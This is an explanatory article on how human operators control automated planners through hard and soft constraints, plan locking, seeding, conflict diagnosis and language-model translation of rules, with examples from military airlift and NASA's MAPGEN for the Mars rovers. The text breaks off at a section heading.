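# Human control over automated planning: constraining, locking and seeding the solutions an algorithm generates

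## Why would anyone need to control a planning algorithm?

Automated planning uses an algorithm, called the planner, to choose a course of action in advance. Airlines use planners to choose routes and altitudes, delivery firms to order their stops, hospitals to fill rosters, and armies to plan cargo movements. The output may be a route, a schedule, an assignment of people to jobs, or a list of steps. Usually a person, called the operator, remains responsible for the plan and can change what the planner does.

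Operators often know things that are missing from the planner's model, such as that a road has flooded, a customer refuses morning deliveries, or two crews do not get along. Researchers study how a person can use such knowledge to shape a plan without doing all the planning by hand. Much of the early work comes from aviation and military logistics. Recent work also covers language models that write plans in ordinary sentences.

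### What a planner does

Three crews, A, B and C, have to do jobs 1, 2 and 3, one each. The crews have different skills, so the number of hours a job takes depends on which crew does it.

| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew A | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Crew B | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Crew C | 4 | 7 | 3 |

There are six ways to share out the work. (A1 means that crew A does job 1.)

| Plan | Total hours |
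|---|---|
| A1-B2-C3 | 10 |
| A2-B3-C1 | 12 |
| A1-B3-C2 | 14 |
| A2-B1-C3 | 15 |
| A3-B2-C1 | 16 |
| A3-B1-C2 | 23 |

These six plans are the solution space, meaning all the plans the planner could return. A hard constraint is a condition that every returned plan must meet. Here, each crew must get exactly one job and each job exactly one crew. Plans that satisfy every hard constraint are feasible, and all six do. The objective is the score to minimise or maximise, here the total hours. A search is a procedure for finding a feasible plan with a good score. With only six plans, the planner can add up the hours for each and return A1-B2-C3.

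Let c(i,j) be the hours that crew i needs for job j, and let x(i,j) be 1 if crew i takes job j and 0 if not. The planner minimises the sum of c(i,j) · x(i,j) over all crews and jobs, subject to the x values adding up to 1 for each crew and for each job.

A soft constraint is a preference that a plan may break at a stated penalty. If the penalty is w hours per breach, the score of a plan with v breaches is its total hours plus w · v. Somebody has to choose w, which means deciding how many extra hours of work are acceptable to avoid one breach.

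Listing every plan quickly becomes impractical. Ten crews and ten jobs allow 3,628,800 plans, and twenty of each allow about 2.4 quintillion. Mathematicians have found faster exact methods for the basic assignment problem, but these tend to fail once an application adds enough extra constraints. Many planners therefore use local search, which repeatedly makes small changes that improve a plan and stops when no small change helps. The resulting plan may not be the best one.

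Real problems are also much messier than a table of hours. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, describes what a planner would have to consider for an airliner already in the air. This includes the plane's position, weight and fuel use, the weather along every route it might take and how uncertain the forecast is, passengers' connections, runway lengths at possible landing sites, and the paths of other aircraft. The crew can change only the altitude, speed, route or destination, but they can choose differently for each leg, say 33,000 feet from Milwaukee to Chicago and 25,000 feet from there to St. Louis, so there are many possible combinations.

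Some constraints on a flight are hard. A plane can't fly without fuel or land on a runway that is too short. Other constraints look hard on paper but are soft in practice. According to the study, 33,000 feet is reserved for eastbound flights over the continental United States, yet air traffic control may let a westbound plane use it when no eastbound traffic is around. The objective combines safety, fuel, time and passenger comfort, which conflict with one another. Smith and colleagues found the objective harder to define than the moves or the constraints, because it was unclear how human flight planners trade one goal against another. A programmer who builds a planner must still decide how it will weigh these goals.

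### Why the best plan in the model can be a bad plan

A planner searches a model of the situation, and the model leaves things out. As a result, planners tend to fail in situations their designers did not model, a problem called brittleness. Smith and colleagues treat brittleness as almost unavoidable because, for any complex real task, both the planner's knowledge and its methods of inference are likely to be incomplete.

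ABSTRIPS, an early planner that the computer scientist Earl Sacerdoti published in 1974, first makes a rough plan from the conditions that matter most and then fills in the detail. In an example from Smith and colleagues, the goal is a cup of coffee. The planner starts with a plan to make the coffee, finds that no shop sells a grinder, goes back to its last choice and switches to buying a cup of coffee. A person might have borrowed a grinder from a neighbour, but ABSTRIPS can return that plan only if a programmer has already put borrowing into the model.

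Myers (2000) warned in *Domain Metatheories* that fully automated planners need a complete and correct description of their domain, and that small omissions or errors can stop them from producing any plan. The operator can see this failure, which makes it less serious than a bad plan with an excellent score.

Optimisation can make the problem worse. Suppose the weather data omit a line of storms. The straight route through the storms then scores best, because the model includes the extra fuel a detour would burn but not the danger it would avoid. A more thorough search won't help, since it will only find the straight route more reliably.

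Designers should fix the model where they can, but Myers points out that a comprehensive description of a domain takes a lot of time and money, that every new application needs its own, and that in rich domains the description has to keep changing. In flight planning, for example, a model that was complete at take-off may be wrong two hours later. Crews rarely follow the initial flight plan exactly, because weather differs from the forecast, congestion keeps planes at lower altitudes, airports close and passengers fall ill.

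Operators also work from incomplete information and can't compare millions of plans, so they aren't necessarily right when they disagree with the planner. But they sometimes know something relevant that the model lacks, and control would then be useful if it let them add that knowledge to the plan with less work than planning from scratch.

### Why a yes or no is not enough

The simplest way to keep a person in charge is to show them the finished plan and ask for approval. Myers describes traditional planners as "black boxes" that take a description of the domain and a set of goals and return a finished plan. This design limits how much a user can influence the plan.

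Rejecting proposed plans gives an operator only limited control. Suppose ten crews must be assigned to ten jobs, one to each job, and the operator rejects a plan because crew A cannot do job 1. Of the 3,628,800 possible plans, 362,880 send crew A to job 1, and the rejection removes only one of them. The algorithm never receives the operator's reason, which would have ruled out all of them, so its next proposal may well have the same fault. Repeated rejection works well enough when there are six possible plans, but when there are millions, the operator can realistically only accept a plan with a known defect or discard it and plan by hand.

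Designers also cannot rely on operators to reject a poor plan. Smith and colleagues tested three designs on thirty airline pilots, and one of the designs caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor change to the flight plan.

Myers adds that even if a model captured every subtlety of its domain, users would often still want to take part in planning so that they understood the plan's structure and the decisions behind it. People who have to defend a plan or repair it at short notice need that understanding, and they gain little of it from only approving the finished plan.

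### Three requirements from military airlift

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, has tried to turn this line of thought into something engineers can build to. McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, phrase the advice of researchers as requirements for a specification, nearly all of them beginning with what the automation "shall" do. A conference paper from the year before describes the method. McDermott, Walker and colleagues (2017), in *Quenching the Thirst for Human-Machine Teaming Guidance*, screened 76 papers, summarised 39 of them and sorted the guidance into ten themes. Calibrated trust is one theme, meaning trust that matches how reliable the planner is in the case at hand. Another is "exploring the solution space", and section 6.5.2 of the guide, which belongs to it, contains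 three requirements about the user's control over how solutions come about:

- People can generate distinct solutions of their own, independently of the automation.
- A person can control the scope of a solution by putting constraints on how the automation solves the problem.
- A person can enter information that the algorithms did not initially take into account, so that the algorithms can use it.

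The guide illustrates the requirement about constraints with "plan locking", in which the operator specifies the aspects of a plan that must not change, such as the location of particular equipment or forces. The operator may prefer not to move the equipment, or moving it may be impractical. The planner treats both cases the same way, but if a lock turns out to make the plan worse, the operator is free to lift it only when it reflects a preference.

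The 2017 paper by McDermott and colleagues gives an example of the requirement about missing information. A military planning system includes a tool that calculates battery and fuel use. The developers rewrite the general requirement so that a logistician or commander can enter how fast they judge the troops will move, given expected casualties and the weight of the supplies. The tool then uses that speed in its fuel calculation.

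Two requirements elsewhere in the guide matter nearly as much. McDermott and colleagues want the automation to tell the user what information it did not consider. For example, a cockpit assistant that recommends a flight path would notify the pilot that it ignored the wind. Without this notice, the pilot has to guess what is missing. They also want a simple way to enter and edit constraints, so that controlling the planner does not itself become a burden.

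McDermott and colleagues describe the whole set of requirements as evidence-based, but for all three in section 6.5.2 they cite a single book chapter, by the cognitive engineer Emilie Roth and five co-authors. The 2017 paper credits the requirement about missing information to an earlier study of air mission replanning, which Roth also co-wrote. So although the three requirements are worded with "shall", they are only design lessons from one group of researchers working on military transport.

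An airlift organisation runs many missions at once, and a delay to one may disrupt several others. *Designing Work-Centered Support for Dynamic Multi-Mission Synchronization* (Roth, Whitaker and colleagues, 2009) describes displays that show these dependencies and let users try out a change to one mission to see its effect on the rest. In an evaluation, users solved replanning problems three times faster with these displays than with a tool like their existing one.

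*Designing Collaborative Planning Systems* (Roth, Depass and colleagues, 2017), the chapter behind the MITRE requirements, describes a tool for comparing possible courses of action in military transport. The tool's simulation needed a detailed specification of the problem, but transport planners seldom have one when a problem first reaches them. They may know only the total weight of the cargo. The developers therefore wrote utilities that convert such a rough description into the detailed input the simulation needs. Early in planning, then, a person may know less than the model requires, contrary to the usual picture in which the person knows more than the model. A system that accepted only complete specifications would exclude the operator while the plan is still easy to change.

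Stephen Smith, a co-author of that chapter, had worked on airlift software years earlier. In *Optimizing for Change*, Kramer and Smith (2002) described a tool that allocates aircraft for the US Air Force's Air Mobility Command, and wrote that even an "optimal" solution is of little use if the people who work with it cannot understand it. They thought this mattered even where an organisation intends to run the planner fully automatically, because somebody still has to validate the system and users have to accept it.

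### Five ways to control a planner

The MITRE requirements leave much of what happens inside the algorithm unspecified, so it helps to separate five controls by what the operator supplies and what changes as a result.

| Control | What the operator supplies | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting | A hard or soft constraint | Which plans are feasible, or how they score |
| Locking | A part of an existing plan to keep | Which parts the planner may still alter |
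| Seeding | A complete or partial plan | Where the search starts |
| Adding information | A fact or estimate missing from the model | The model, and through it the feasible plans or their scores |
| Planning independently | A plan made without first seeing the planner's suggestion | Nothing in the planner; the operator has a second plan to compare |

Limiting and locking both fall under the guide's requirement about constraints, and a programmer may well implement them with the same code. But an operator can set a limit such as "no crew works past six" before any plan exists, whereas a lock refers to a plan that somebody has already made.

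Limiting is also similar to adding information. An operator who learns of roadworks can forbid the road, or enter the expected forty-minute delay and let the planner calculate whether the road is still worth taking. Forbidding the road is quicker, but it rules the road out even for trips where every alternative is worse.

Seeding has no counterpart in section 6.5.2. McDermott and colleagues use the word for the reverse arrangement, in which the automation provides a first analysis to start human thinking. As the table uses the term, a seed comes from a person, and the algorithm starts its search from it. An independent solution may look exactly like a seed, and an operator may later use it as one. It is independent because the person drew it up before the planner's answer could influence it.

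## How can an operator limit which plans are considered?

An operator limits a planner by adding constraints before it searches. In the three-crew example, the operator might add "crew A does not do job 1". This rules out two of the six plans, including the best one, so the best plan left takes 12 hours instead of 10. Adding "crew B does not do job 1" instead would not have ruled out the 10-hour plan, because B does job 2 in that plan.

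Adding a constraint cannot bring the best score below 10 hours. If F is the set of feasible plans and F′ is the set that remains after a new constraint, every plan in F′ is also in F, so the minimum over F′ is equal to or greater than the minimum over F. The operator adds constraints to account for something the score leaves out, for instance that crew A has no licence for job 1.

This rule applies to the best plan that exists. On a large problem, the planner may stop at a good plan that isn't the best, and adding a constraint sometimes leads it to a better one.

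### Hard and soft constraints

Hard constraints suit physical facts and legal rules but work badly for preferences and round-number limits. If "no crew works past six" is hard, the planner discards a plan that saves three hours but ends at 6:05, and the operator never sees it. Several hard constraints that each look reasonable can also together rule out every plan.

With a soft constraint, the result depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose "crew A does not do job 1" carries a penalty of w hours. The best plan that satisfies this constraint takes 12 hours, and the best plan that breaks it scores 10 + w, so the planner keeps A off job 1 only if w is more than 2. An operator who chose w = 1 would find A on job 1 and might well think the planner had ignored the instruction. The threshold of 2 depends on the table of hours, so the same penalty can give the opposite result if the jobs take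 longer. A soft constraint is therefore a poor way to express anything that must never happen.

One way to avoid confusion is to separate hard rules from soft ones with a command instead of a numerical weight, so that nobody has to guess whether a weight of 1,000 means a rule must never be broken. Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions*, designed a small scheduling language in which every rule is hard unless the writer uses the command "penalize".

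### Single choices, timing and whole trajectories

In one small study, people mostly wanted to change single choices in a plan. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 people automatically generated plans in three settings and collected 168 questions. Nearly all began with "why", and about 90% had the form "why this rather than that?", which implies a constraint because the person is asking for a plan with the alternative. In 75 questions, people asked why the plan included some action at all; in 35, why it used one action rather than another at a particular point; and in 17, why an action was missing. Only 24 were about order or timing, such as why a robot unloaded one pallet before another.

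Some requirements apply to the whole trajectory, meaning every situation the plan passes through from start to finish. "No vehicle's fuel ever drops below five units" is one. Linear temporal logic is a notation for such requirements. It adds symbols for time to ordinary logic, chiefly □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually". Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, translate the sentence "never bring kids shopping" as

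□ ¬at(kid, store)

which reads "at every moment, it is not the case that the kid is at the store".

To enforce a formula like this, a planner can run a small state machine alongside the plan. After each action, the machine records whether the requirement holds so far, fails for now, or has failed permanently. One visit to the store permanently breaks the "never" rule, so if the rule is hard, the planner can abandon that partial plan immediately. A rule with ◇, such as "the kids eventually eat", fails only until they eat.

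Researchers usually describe planning problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), and its third version has keywords for common constraints on plans, including "always", "at-most-once" and "sometime-after".

### Asking "why not?"

Krarup's group built a tool that answers such questions by solving a second, more restricted problem. In their example, two robots, Tom and Jerry, move two pallets around a warehouse with six shelves. A robot has to set up a shelf before anyone can store a pallet there, and it can't do so while carrying a pallet. The planner returns a plan lasting 20.003 minutes, in which Tom sets up both destination shelves and Jerry carries both pallets. Early in the plan, Tom passes shelf 6, which holds pallet 2, so a user might ask why Tom doesn't pick it up.

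1. The user chooses the question form "Why is this action not used, rather than being used?" and fills in "Tom loads pallet 2 at shelf 6".
2. The software adds a new fact to the model, "Tom has loaded pallet 2 at shelf 6", which is false at the start.
3. It replaces the loading action with a copy that has the same conditions and effects but also makes the new fact true.
4. It adds the fact to the goal, so that only plans containing the requested action count as solutions.
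5. The original planner solves the changed problem, and a separate program checks that the result is also valid in the original model.
6. The screen shows the two plans side by side with their costs, and colours mark the actions that are new, moved or gone.

The new plan takes 23.502 minutes, about three and a half minutes longer than the old one. Tom sets up both shelves, goes back for the pallet and delivers it, while Jerry waits one shelf away with the other pallet until Tom is out of the way.

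The other questions work in a similar way. To forbid an action, the software adds the fact "not done yet" to the initial state, makes the action delete that fact, and requires the fact in the goal. To confine an action to a time window, it makes the action depend on a fact that is true only during that window. To swap one action for another at a given point, it keeps the earlier part of the plan and replans from there. In every case the planner receives an ordinary planning problem, so in theory any planner that supports the same version of PDDL will work.

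The method enforces only what the user literally asked for. When Krarup and colleagues asked why Tom did not set up shelf 4, the planner returned a plan in which Tom sets up shelf 4 and nobody uses it. They then required the setup to contribute to a goal. In the resulting 29.003-minute plan, Tom puts a pallet down on shelf 4 and picks it up again.

An estimate of how much a constraint worsens a plan is also only as reliable as the planner's search. The researchers added random constraints to benchmark problems, and on the harder ones many of the constrained plans were better than the originals. The largest improvement shortened a plan of about 256 time units by about 85 units, so the original plan cannot have been optimal. For 86 of 840 constrained problems, the planner found no plan within the time limit but had not proved any of them impossible, so an operator should not treat a failed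 search as proof that no plan exists.

Twenty volunteers tried the tool on the warehouse plan. Ten saw the old and new plans with the differences coloured and the costs highlighted, and ten saw them without these aids. The first group asked 5.1 questions on average and gave a median satisfaction rating of 4 out of 5. The second group asked 3.7 questions and gave a median rating of 3. The reported p-value, about one in ten million, looks too small for a comparison of twenty people, probably because the test counted each person's many ratings as independent. Both groups could ask "why not?", so the experiment is evidence for highlighting differences but provides little evidence about the value of the questions themselves. It also did not measure whether anyone chose a better plan. Several participants still wanted reasons, and one hoped for an explanation "showing the logic behind the reason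 that a specific action has been decided".

Businesses ask similar "what if?" questions. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025) describes a system in which a language model turns a manager's question into a small change to the mathematical model of a supply chain. The planning tool solves the changed model, and the manager uses the result only for comparison with the existing plan. This separation matters because a manager may want to know the cost of closing a warehouse without actually closing it.

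### Strategies as soft constraints

An operator may also have a general idea of how to solve a problem before seeing any plan. Kim, Banks and Shah (2017), in *Collaborative Planning with Encoding of Users’ High-level Strategies*, tested whether such ideas help a planner. They asked 36 people, mostly students, to solve two benchmark problems each, flying passengers between cities and dividing observations among satellites. Each problem came in three versions: a simple one, one with numerical quantities such as fuel, and one with actions that overlap in time. Each participant got the same version of both problems and had 30 minutes per problem to write down a strategy and make a plan.

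Two experimenters then translated the strategies into PDDL by hand. For example, they turned "Try to fly using plane1 as much as possible" into a rule that any passenger in a plane should always be in plane 1. They could translate 53 of the 72 strategies, and the rest were too vague, like the advice to "pass by any bottlenecks".

Kim's team made the strategies soft because a hard constraint could have left the planner with no solution whenever a strategy was poor or impossible. Breaking a strategy cost 20% of the estimated cost of the problem. The planner had 30 minutes of computing time, and the researchers scored its plans by the original objective, without the penalties. Lower costs are better:

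| Problem | Planner alone | Planner with strategies | People's own plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights, simple | 53 | 52.1 | 44.7 |
| Flights, quantities | 18,210 | 15,840 | 7,869 |
| Flights, timing | 806 | 707 | 656 |
| Satellites, simple | 43 | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Satellites, quantities | 199.8 | 168 | 157.8 |
| Satellites, timing | 51 | 46 | 40.3 |

The paper reports an average improvement of 12.6%, which matches the mean for the four problems with quantities or timing, where the gains were statistically significant. The mean for all six problems is about 8%.

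Constraints cannot improve the best possible score, but the strategies helped because the planner had not found the best plan, and they pointed its search towards better ones. The simple satellite problem fits this explanation. The planner's own plan there was already optimal, with a score of 43 (lower is better), so the strategies could not improve on it. Four of the ten strategies still led to a plan with a score of 43, and the average rose only to 44.1. Hard constraints might have done much more damage.

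The last column shows that in five of the six problems, people's own plans had a lower average cost than those the planner made with their strategies, which means much of what they knew did not reach the planner. However, 6 of people's 72 plans were invalid. Kim and colleagues chose moderate-sized problems that a person could solve in half an hour, and they suspect that larger ones would overwhelm people.

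Encoding the strategies also took more than adding constraints, and an ordinary operator could not have done it alone. Thirteen strategies changed the objective, for example by adding the number of flights to the cost, and fifteen needed new variables in the model.

### When no plan is left

Suppose the operator of the three crews gives these instructions, all of them hard:

- A not on job 1
- B on job 2
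- C not on job 1

No plan satisfies all three. Somebody has to do job 1, B is busy with job 2, and the operator has ruled out A and C. Yet any two of the instructions are compatible, so dropping one brings back at least one plan:

| Instruction dropped | Best plan restored | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| A not on job 1 | A1-B2-C3 | 10 |
| B on job 2 | A2-B1-C3 | 15 |
| C not on job 1 | A3-B2-C1 | 16 |

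The three instructions form a minimal conflict set because no plan satisfies all of them, but removing any one makes a plan possible. Researchers also call this a minimal unsatisfiable subset or an irreducible infeasible subsystem. A minimal correction set is a set of constraints that makes a plan possible when all of them are removed, but not when only some are. Here each instruction is a minimal correction set by itself.

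A simple mechanical procedure can find a conflict among hundreds of constraints. One method in *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2025) deletes constraints one at a time and checks after each deletion whether a plan exists. Suppose the operator had also ordered "C not on job 2". The procedure removes that instruction first, still finds no plan, and leaves it out. It then removes "A not on job 1", finds a plan, and puts the instruction back. The same happens with the other two, so the procedure ends with the three instructions that conflict.

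If the planner reports only "infeasible", the operator has to find the cause by trial and error. A useful report would list the three instructions in the operator's own words, the rule that connects them (somebody has to do job 1), and the ways to resolve the conflict, with the drawbacks of each.

The program should leave the choice of repair to the operator. Commercial solvers can repair a model automatically by relaxing constraints at a penalty, but *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models* (2025) points out that methods that seek the smallest repair often overlook the user's preferences. In the crew example, all three repairs are equally small. A program that broke the tie by total hours would put A on job 1, which is the worst choice if A has no licence for it.

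*Trustworthy and Explainable Decision-Making for Workforce allocation* (Strahl, Hall and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype from Airbus and KU Leuven that assigns teams of workers to tasks. When constraints conflict, the prototype gives the user three ways to restore a plan. The user can go through the conflicts one by one and choose a constraint to relax in each. The tool can also propose a complete set of constraints to relax; the user accepts some of them, and the tool calculates a new set for what remains. The third way is to make every task optional and give each a priority, so that the planner drops the least important tasks. This turns hard constraints into soft ones and brings back the problem of choosing weights. Strahl and colleagues had not yet tested the tool with users.

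A tool can also use conflicts to answer "why not?" when a plan does exist. In *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026) turn the user's question into a constraint and look for a plan that meets it and scores at least as well as the current one. If the user asked "why isn't A on job 2?", the crew planner would look for a plan that puts A on job 2 and takes at most 10 hours. No such plan exists, and the minimal conflict contains the reasons. A language model then puts them into words. It gave more of the relevant reasons and made fewer errors with this structure to work from than without it. Krarup's tool shows how much worse the alternative would be, and this one also explains why, which some of Krarup's participants had asked for.

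Large problems have too many conflicts to list. Fouilhé's group had 131 people plan a family's afternoon with 19 possible goals, which produced 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal corrections. About half the participants chose questions from a fixed menu and got template answers, while the others could type questions to a language model. Average scores were almost the same, 20.8 out of 27 with the language model and 20.5 with the templates, though people found the language model more helpful. The study did not include a group without explanations, because an earlier study had found that explaining conflicts works better than explaining nothing. These results suggest that operators benefit from information about conflicts, but that getting it through conversation brings little measurable improvement in their plans.

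### From a sentence to a constraint

Even with practice, Kim's experimenters needed about three minutes to encode each strategy. Language models can now translate strategies into constraints for a conventional solver to enforce. The solver applies every constraint it is given to the whole schedule, whereas a language model might drop one partway through. But if the translation omits or misstates a constraint, the solver won't correct the error.

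Sharma and Sharma compared three ways of using small language models on 300 scheduling problems described in words. With the best of these models, 23.7% of schedules were feasible when the model wrote the schedule itself, and 21.7% when it wrote code for a solver. When it described the problem in the researchers' small scheduling language and a solver produced the schedule, 55.3% were feasible. The language has only seven commands, so the model has fewer decisions to get wrong.

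Extra conditions are hard for larger models as well. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) took standard planning puzzles and added one sentence to each, such as "If you move the red block you must move the yellow block immediately after." They tested four reasoning models, both as planners and as translators into four formal languages, and the added sentence roughly halved performance. This is discouraging for operators who want to control a planner in plain words, because they would type sentences like that one.

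Measured accuracy in translating natural language into temporal logic varies widely. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), GPT-4o produced a formula with the right meaning in 14.7% of cases after seeing five examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 15.4%, and the paper's own system in 27.8%. Both general models date from 2024, and newer ones do much better on some material. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) found that current models translated most requirements perfectly or almost perfectly, but kept failing on a few. Better models explain only part of the gap, because the two papers used different test sets.

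GPT-4o's formulas were grammatical 78.2% of the time, but they were correct far less often. The errors were usually names that did not match the ones the model was given, or names it had invented. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026), success fell as the underlying formula became more complex, and sentence length predicted success less reliably. An operator therefore can't assume that a short request will be translated correctly. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) reports high accuracy on the informal goals of video game testers, along with some syntax errors and false positives.

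A syntax error stops the solver, but it keeps running if the translator omits an instruction. If the translator drops "C not on job 1" from the three conflicting instructions, the solver no longer reports a conflict and returns A3-B2-C1 at 16 hours. This plan satisfies the remaining instructions but puts C on the forbidden job. Anyone would notice the mistake with three crews, but probably not with three hundred.

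The operator therefore needs to see the translated constraint as well as the plan. *VeriPlan* (2025) presents a system that translates a user's rules into temporal logic, then shows the result in plain language so the user can check it. The user also sets how strictly each rule applies, so the system does not have to infer from the wording whether "I'd rather not drive at night" is a hard or soft constraint.

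## How can part of a plan be locked while the rest changes?

A lock keeps part of an existing plan as it is while the planner reworks the rest. For example, a dispatcher who has already phoned crew A about its job can lock that assignment and ask for a better arrangement of crews B and C.

### What a lock does inside the planner

The simplest lock fixes the value of a variable. Locking crew A to job 2 sets x(A,2) to 1, which forces x(A,1), x(A,3), x(B,2) and x(C,2) to be 0. Five of the nine variables are now constants. The planner only has to assign jobs 1 and 3 to crews B and C, which leaves two of the six possible plans. With ten crews and ten jobs, five locks reduce the millions of possible plans to 120.

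Operators can lock other things too:

| What the operator locks | Example | What the planner may still change |
|---|---|---|
| A value | Crew A does job 2 | The other crews' jobs |
| A time window | The photograph starts between 10:00 and 12:00 | The exact start time within the window |
| An order | The drive comes before the photograph | Both start times |
| A resource | Van 3 stays with crew B | Which jobs B does with it |
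| A whole sub-plan | Warm the camera, take six pictures, switch off | When the block starts |

Locking a time window or an order narrows the values the planner may try, but the planner can still choose among them unless the window has zero length, which fixes the start time.

Fixing a whole sub-plan can also make a plan easier to check. *Deep RL for Fast Long-Horizon Operations Scheduling* (2026) describes a scheduler for a NASA space observatory that arranges ready-made blocks of activities instead of single images. Operators first certify that each block obeys the instrument's rules, then check that the sequence of blocks stays within the spacecraft's power and temperature limits. They don't have to recheck the inside of a block for every new schedule because it stays the same.

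### What a lock costs

The loss from a lock is the best score with the lock minus the best score without it, which is 10 hours for the three crews.

| Lock | Best plan | Hours | Price | Price if A cannot do job 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A on job 1 | A1-B2-C3 | 10 | 0 | No plan exists |
| A on job 2 | A2-B3-C1 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| A on job 3 | A3-B2-C1 | 16 | 6 | 4 |

The last column shows what happens if A has no licence for job 1. The 10-hour plan is then unusable, and the best usable plan takes 12 hours. That plan already puts A on job 2, so locking A to job 2 adds no time. The dispatcher may have set the lock for this reason, and software that flagged it as wasting two hours would be comparing it with an impossible plan. Locking A to job 3 would still waste four hours, though, so a good reason to keep A off job 1 doesn't justify every lock that does so. Entering A's lack of a licence as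 a constraint would leave the planner more options than either lock.

Two locks together can add more time than the sum of what each adds alone. Locking C to job 3 adds no time, because the best plan already puts C there, and locking A to job 2 adds two hours. Applying both locks forces B onto job 1 and adds five hours, raising the total to 15.

### Charging for changes instead of forbidding them

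A planner can also protect an existing plan by adding a penalty to the score for every change. Suppose the crews already have the 10-hour plan, A1-B2-C3, when the dispatcher learns that crew A can't do job 1. Let p be the penalty, in hours, for each crew that switches jobs.

| New plan | Hours | Crews that switch | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2-B3-C1 | 12 | 3 | 12 + 3p |
| A2-B1-C3 | 15 | 2 | 15 + 2p |
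| A3-B2-C1 | 16 | 2 | 16 + 2p |
| A3-B1-C2 | 23 | 3 | 23 + 3p |

If the penalty p is less than 3, the planner chooses the 12-hour plan and every crew switches jobs, but if p is more than 3, it chooses the 15-hour plan and C keeps job 3. With no penalty, a planner will reassign every crew even if that saves only a minute.

That matters to people already acting on the plan. Crew C may have loaded its tools for job 3 and told the customer when to expect the crew, and the table of hours doesn't include either. Anyone who misses the update will also keep following the old plan, and people are more likely to miss updates when they are frequent.

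This penalty is a soft constraint, so the algorithm can still make a change that improves the plan enough to outweigh it. That suits commitments that people would rather keep but could break. Some systems also offer graded locks, called mobilities, which leave an item partly free.

### MAPGEN and the Mars rovers

NASA landed two rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, on Mars in January 2004, and its staff had to write a new plan for each rover every Martian day. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, describes the software the staff used. During the main mission, the ground team had 19.5 hours to study the latest data, agree on scientific goals, build a plan and turn it into commands. Scientists asked for more than a rover could do so that none of its capacity was wasted. A staff member called the Tactical Activity Planner fitted their requests into a plan that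 obeyed the safety rules, then defended it at an approval meeting.

MAPGEN combined a constraint-based planner with an existing plan editor that could detect broken rules but couldn't help fix them. When the operator moved one activity, the software moved others as needed to satisfy every constraint. This is called active constraint enforcement.

In *Drudgery Relieving Commands for Mixed Initiative Planning*, Barrett and Starbird explain how an operator can move selected activities within a plan, using an example much like this one. Four activities, P, Q, R and S, must follow one another. Each lasts five minutes, and Q must start no more than ten minutes after P starts. The operator selects Q and R and drags them to a later time.

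| Q and R move by | P starts | Q starts | R starts | S starts | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 0 | 5 | 10 | 18 | Starting position |
| 3 minutes | 0 | 8 | 13 | 18 | R now ends just as S starts |
| 5 minutes | 0 | 10 | 15 | 20 | R has pushed S, and Q is at its ten-minute limit |
| 7 minutes | 2 | 12 | 17 | 22 | Q has pulled P along |

If the operator has pinned P at 0, the drag stops after five minutes.

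Each rule about two activities X and Y has the form

start(X) + low ≤ start(Y) ≤ start(X) + high

Before the user drags anything, the software works out all the limits that the rules together imply. For instance, S must start at least ten minutes after Q, because R has to fit between them. During the drag, every unselected activity stays put if its start time is still allowed, and otherwise moves to the nearest allowed time. Barrett and Starbird's version looks instantaneous with a day's worth of activities. A pin is the same kind of rule, with "low" and "high" equal.

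To keep the plan stable, MAPGEN also stored a reference schedule of where the user had last placed each activity. After each change, it searched for a valid plan close to that schedule. Bresina and colleagues considered staying close to the existing plan the key to making the automation feel natural.

The planner added some of the constraints. A rover must not move its arm while driving, so the planner had to put one activity before the other, though often either order would do. MAPGEN then kept that order during ordinary moves, so dragging one activity pushed the other ahead of it. Staff who wanted to reverse the order could use a "super-move", which temporarily relaxed the constraints the planner had added.

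Staff could also have MAPGEN build the whole plan automatically with its "plan all" command. The command came close to scheduling the maximum number of observations, but staff rarely used it because the resulting plans had no structure they could explain at the approval meeting and often did not reflect preferences that nobody had encoded. Staff preferred to select a few requests at a time and have MAPGEN fit them into the plan so far. They ended up with a similar plan, but understood it better and had a complete plan ready at almost any moment.

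### What the rover staff asked for

MAPGEN could move any activity to satisfy a rule unless a constraint prevented it. Staff wanted to limit this by locking parts of the plan, such as a stretch of the day or a chosen set of activities. The reference schedule made unnecessary changes less likely but didn't guarantee that a finished morning would stay the same while staff planned the afternoon.

They had other requests too:

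- **Breaking rules for a while.** Staff sometimes wanted to work on a plan that was temporarily invalid. The developers designed a way to switch rules off and on again but never got to build it.
- **Stating preferences.** A scientist could require a reading between 10:00 and 15:00, but could not ask for it to be as near noon as possible. Staff could approximate this by repeatedly tightening the window, which took too long.
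- **Asking about trade-offs.** Staff wanted to know, for example, which activities they would have to drop to allow a longer drive.

The clearest lesson, according to Bresina's group, was that MAPGEN needed to give better explanations, especially when it would not place an activity where the operator wanted it. It could list a set of conflicting constraints, but the list might contain hundreds, and only the developers used this feature during planning. Many of the constraints were ordering choices that the planner had made earlier, so an operator could not easily tell whether the obstacle was a safety rule or an arbitrary ordering that the planner could have reversed.

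These findings are the developers' observations of a working mission, so they are good evidence of what staff wanted, but not of how much locks would have improved the plans.

### Barrett and Starbird's simpler commands

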